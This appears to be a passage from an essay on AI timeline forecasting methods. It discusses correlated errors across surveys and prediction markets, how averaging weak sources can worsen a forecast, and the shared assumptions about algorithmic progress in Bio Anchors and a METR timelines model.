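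The RAND report also describes a field with few independent models and modellers, whose shared social circles and incentives can lead to correlated errors. This weakens one of the report's main findings, that the shift towards earlier dates in surveys, prediction markets and compute models is a strong signal because the methods are independent. Researchers' median date for high-level machine intelligence moved from 2060 in the 2022 survey to 2047 in the 2023 survey, and the Metaculus forecast moved from about 2070 in 2020 to about 2033 in early 2026. But survey respondents and Metaculus users saw many of the same model releases, and the RAND report notes that prediction markets often move quickly after a major one. The shift is good evidence that AI progressed faster than people had expected, but it doesn't provide several independent measurements of how far AI still has to go.

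### When a mixture does worse

Adding weak sources can make a forecast worse. Suppose one source has a standard error of 0.1 OOM a year and two others have 0.3, all independent. A simple average of the three has a standard error of 0.145, which is worse than using the best source alone. Ideal weights would lower the error slightly, to 0.09, but choosing them requires knowing how accurate each source is.

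Epoch's review may be an example of such dilution. Bio Anchors, the model Epoch's staff trusted most, had a median of 2052, and adding the four other models moved it to 2089. Most forecasters have since moved in the opposite direction, towards the early 2030s or sooner. Nobody knows yet which date is closest, but a forecaster who had used only Bio Anchors would have needed a smaller correction to match them.

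A mixture can also cover uncertainty in just one of the inputs. Cotra averaged over six ways of estimating the compute requirement but gave each trend a fixed path. Suppose that one estimate of a 12 OOM gap is off by 2 OOM. At her growth rate of 0.67 OOM a year, that error shifts the forecast by 3 years, and averaging six independent estimates would cut the shift to 1.2 years. In the same example, her use of 1.3x a year for algorithmic progress instead of 3x added 6.3 years to the wait, an error that more estimates of the compute requirement would not have revealed.

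The August mixture has the same gap. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) reworked the AI Futures Project's earlier model without time horizons and found that model's conclusions fairly robust to simplification. It identified two main uncertainties, which are how to measure algorithmic progress and how effective compute translates into automation of real tasks. Uplift, revenue and the time horizon are three ways to estimate how compute translates into automation, but all three rely on the same projection of algorithmic progress. Running each method with several different rates of algorithmic progress would show how far the three dates can move together.
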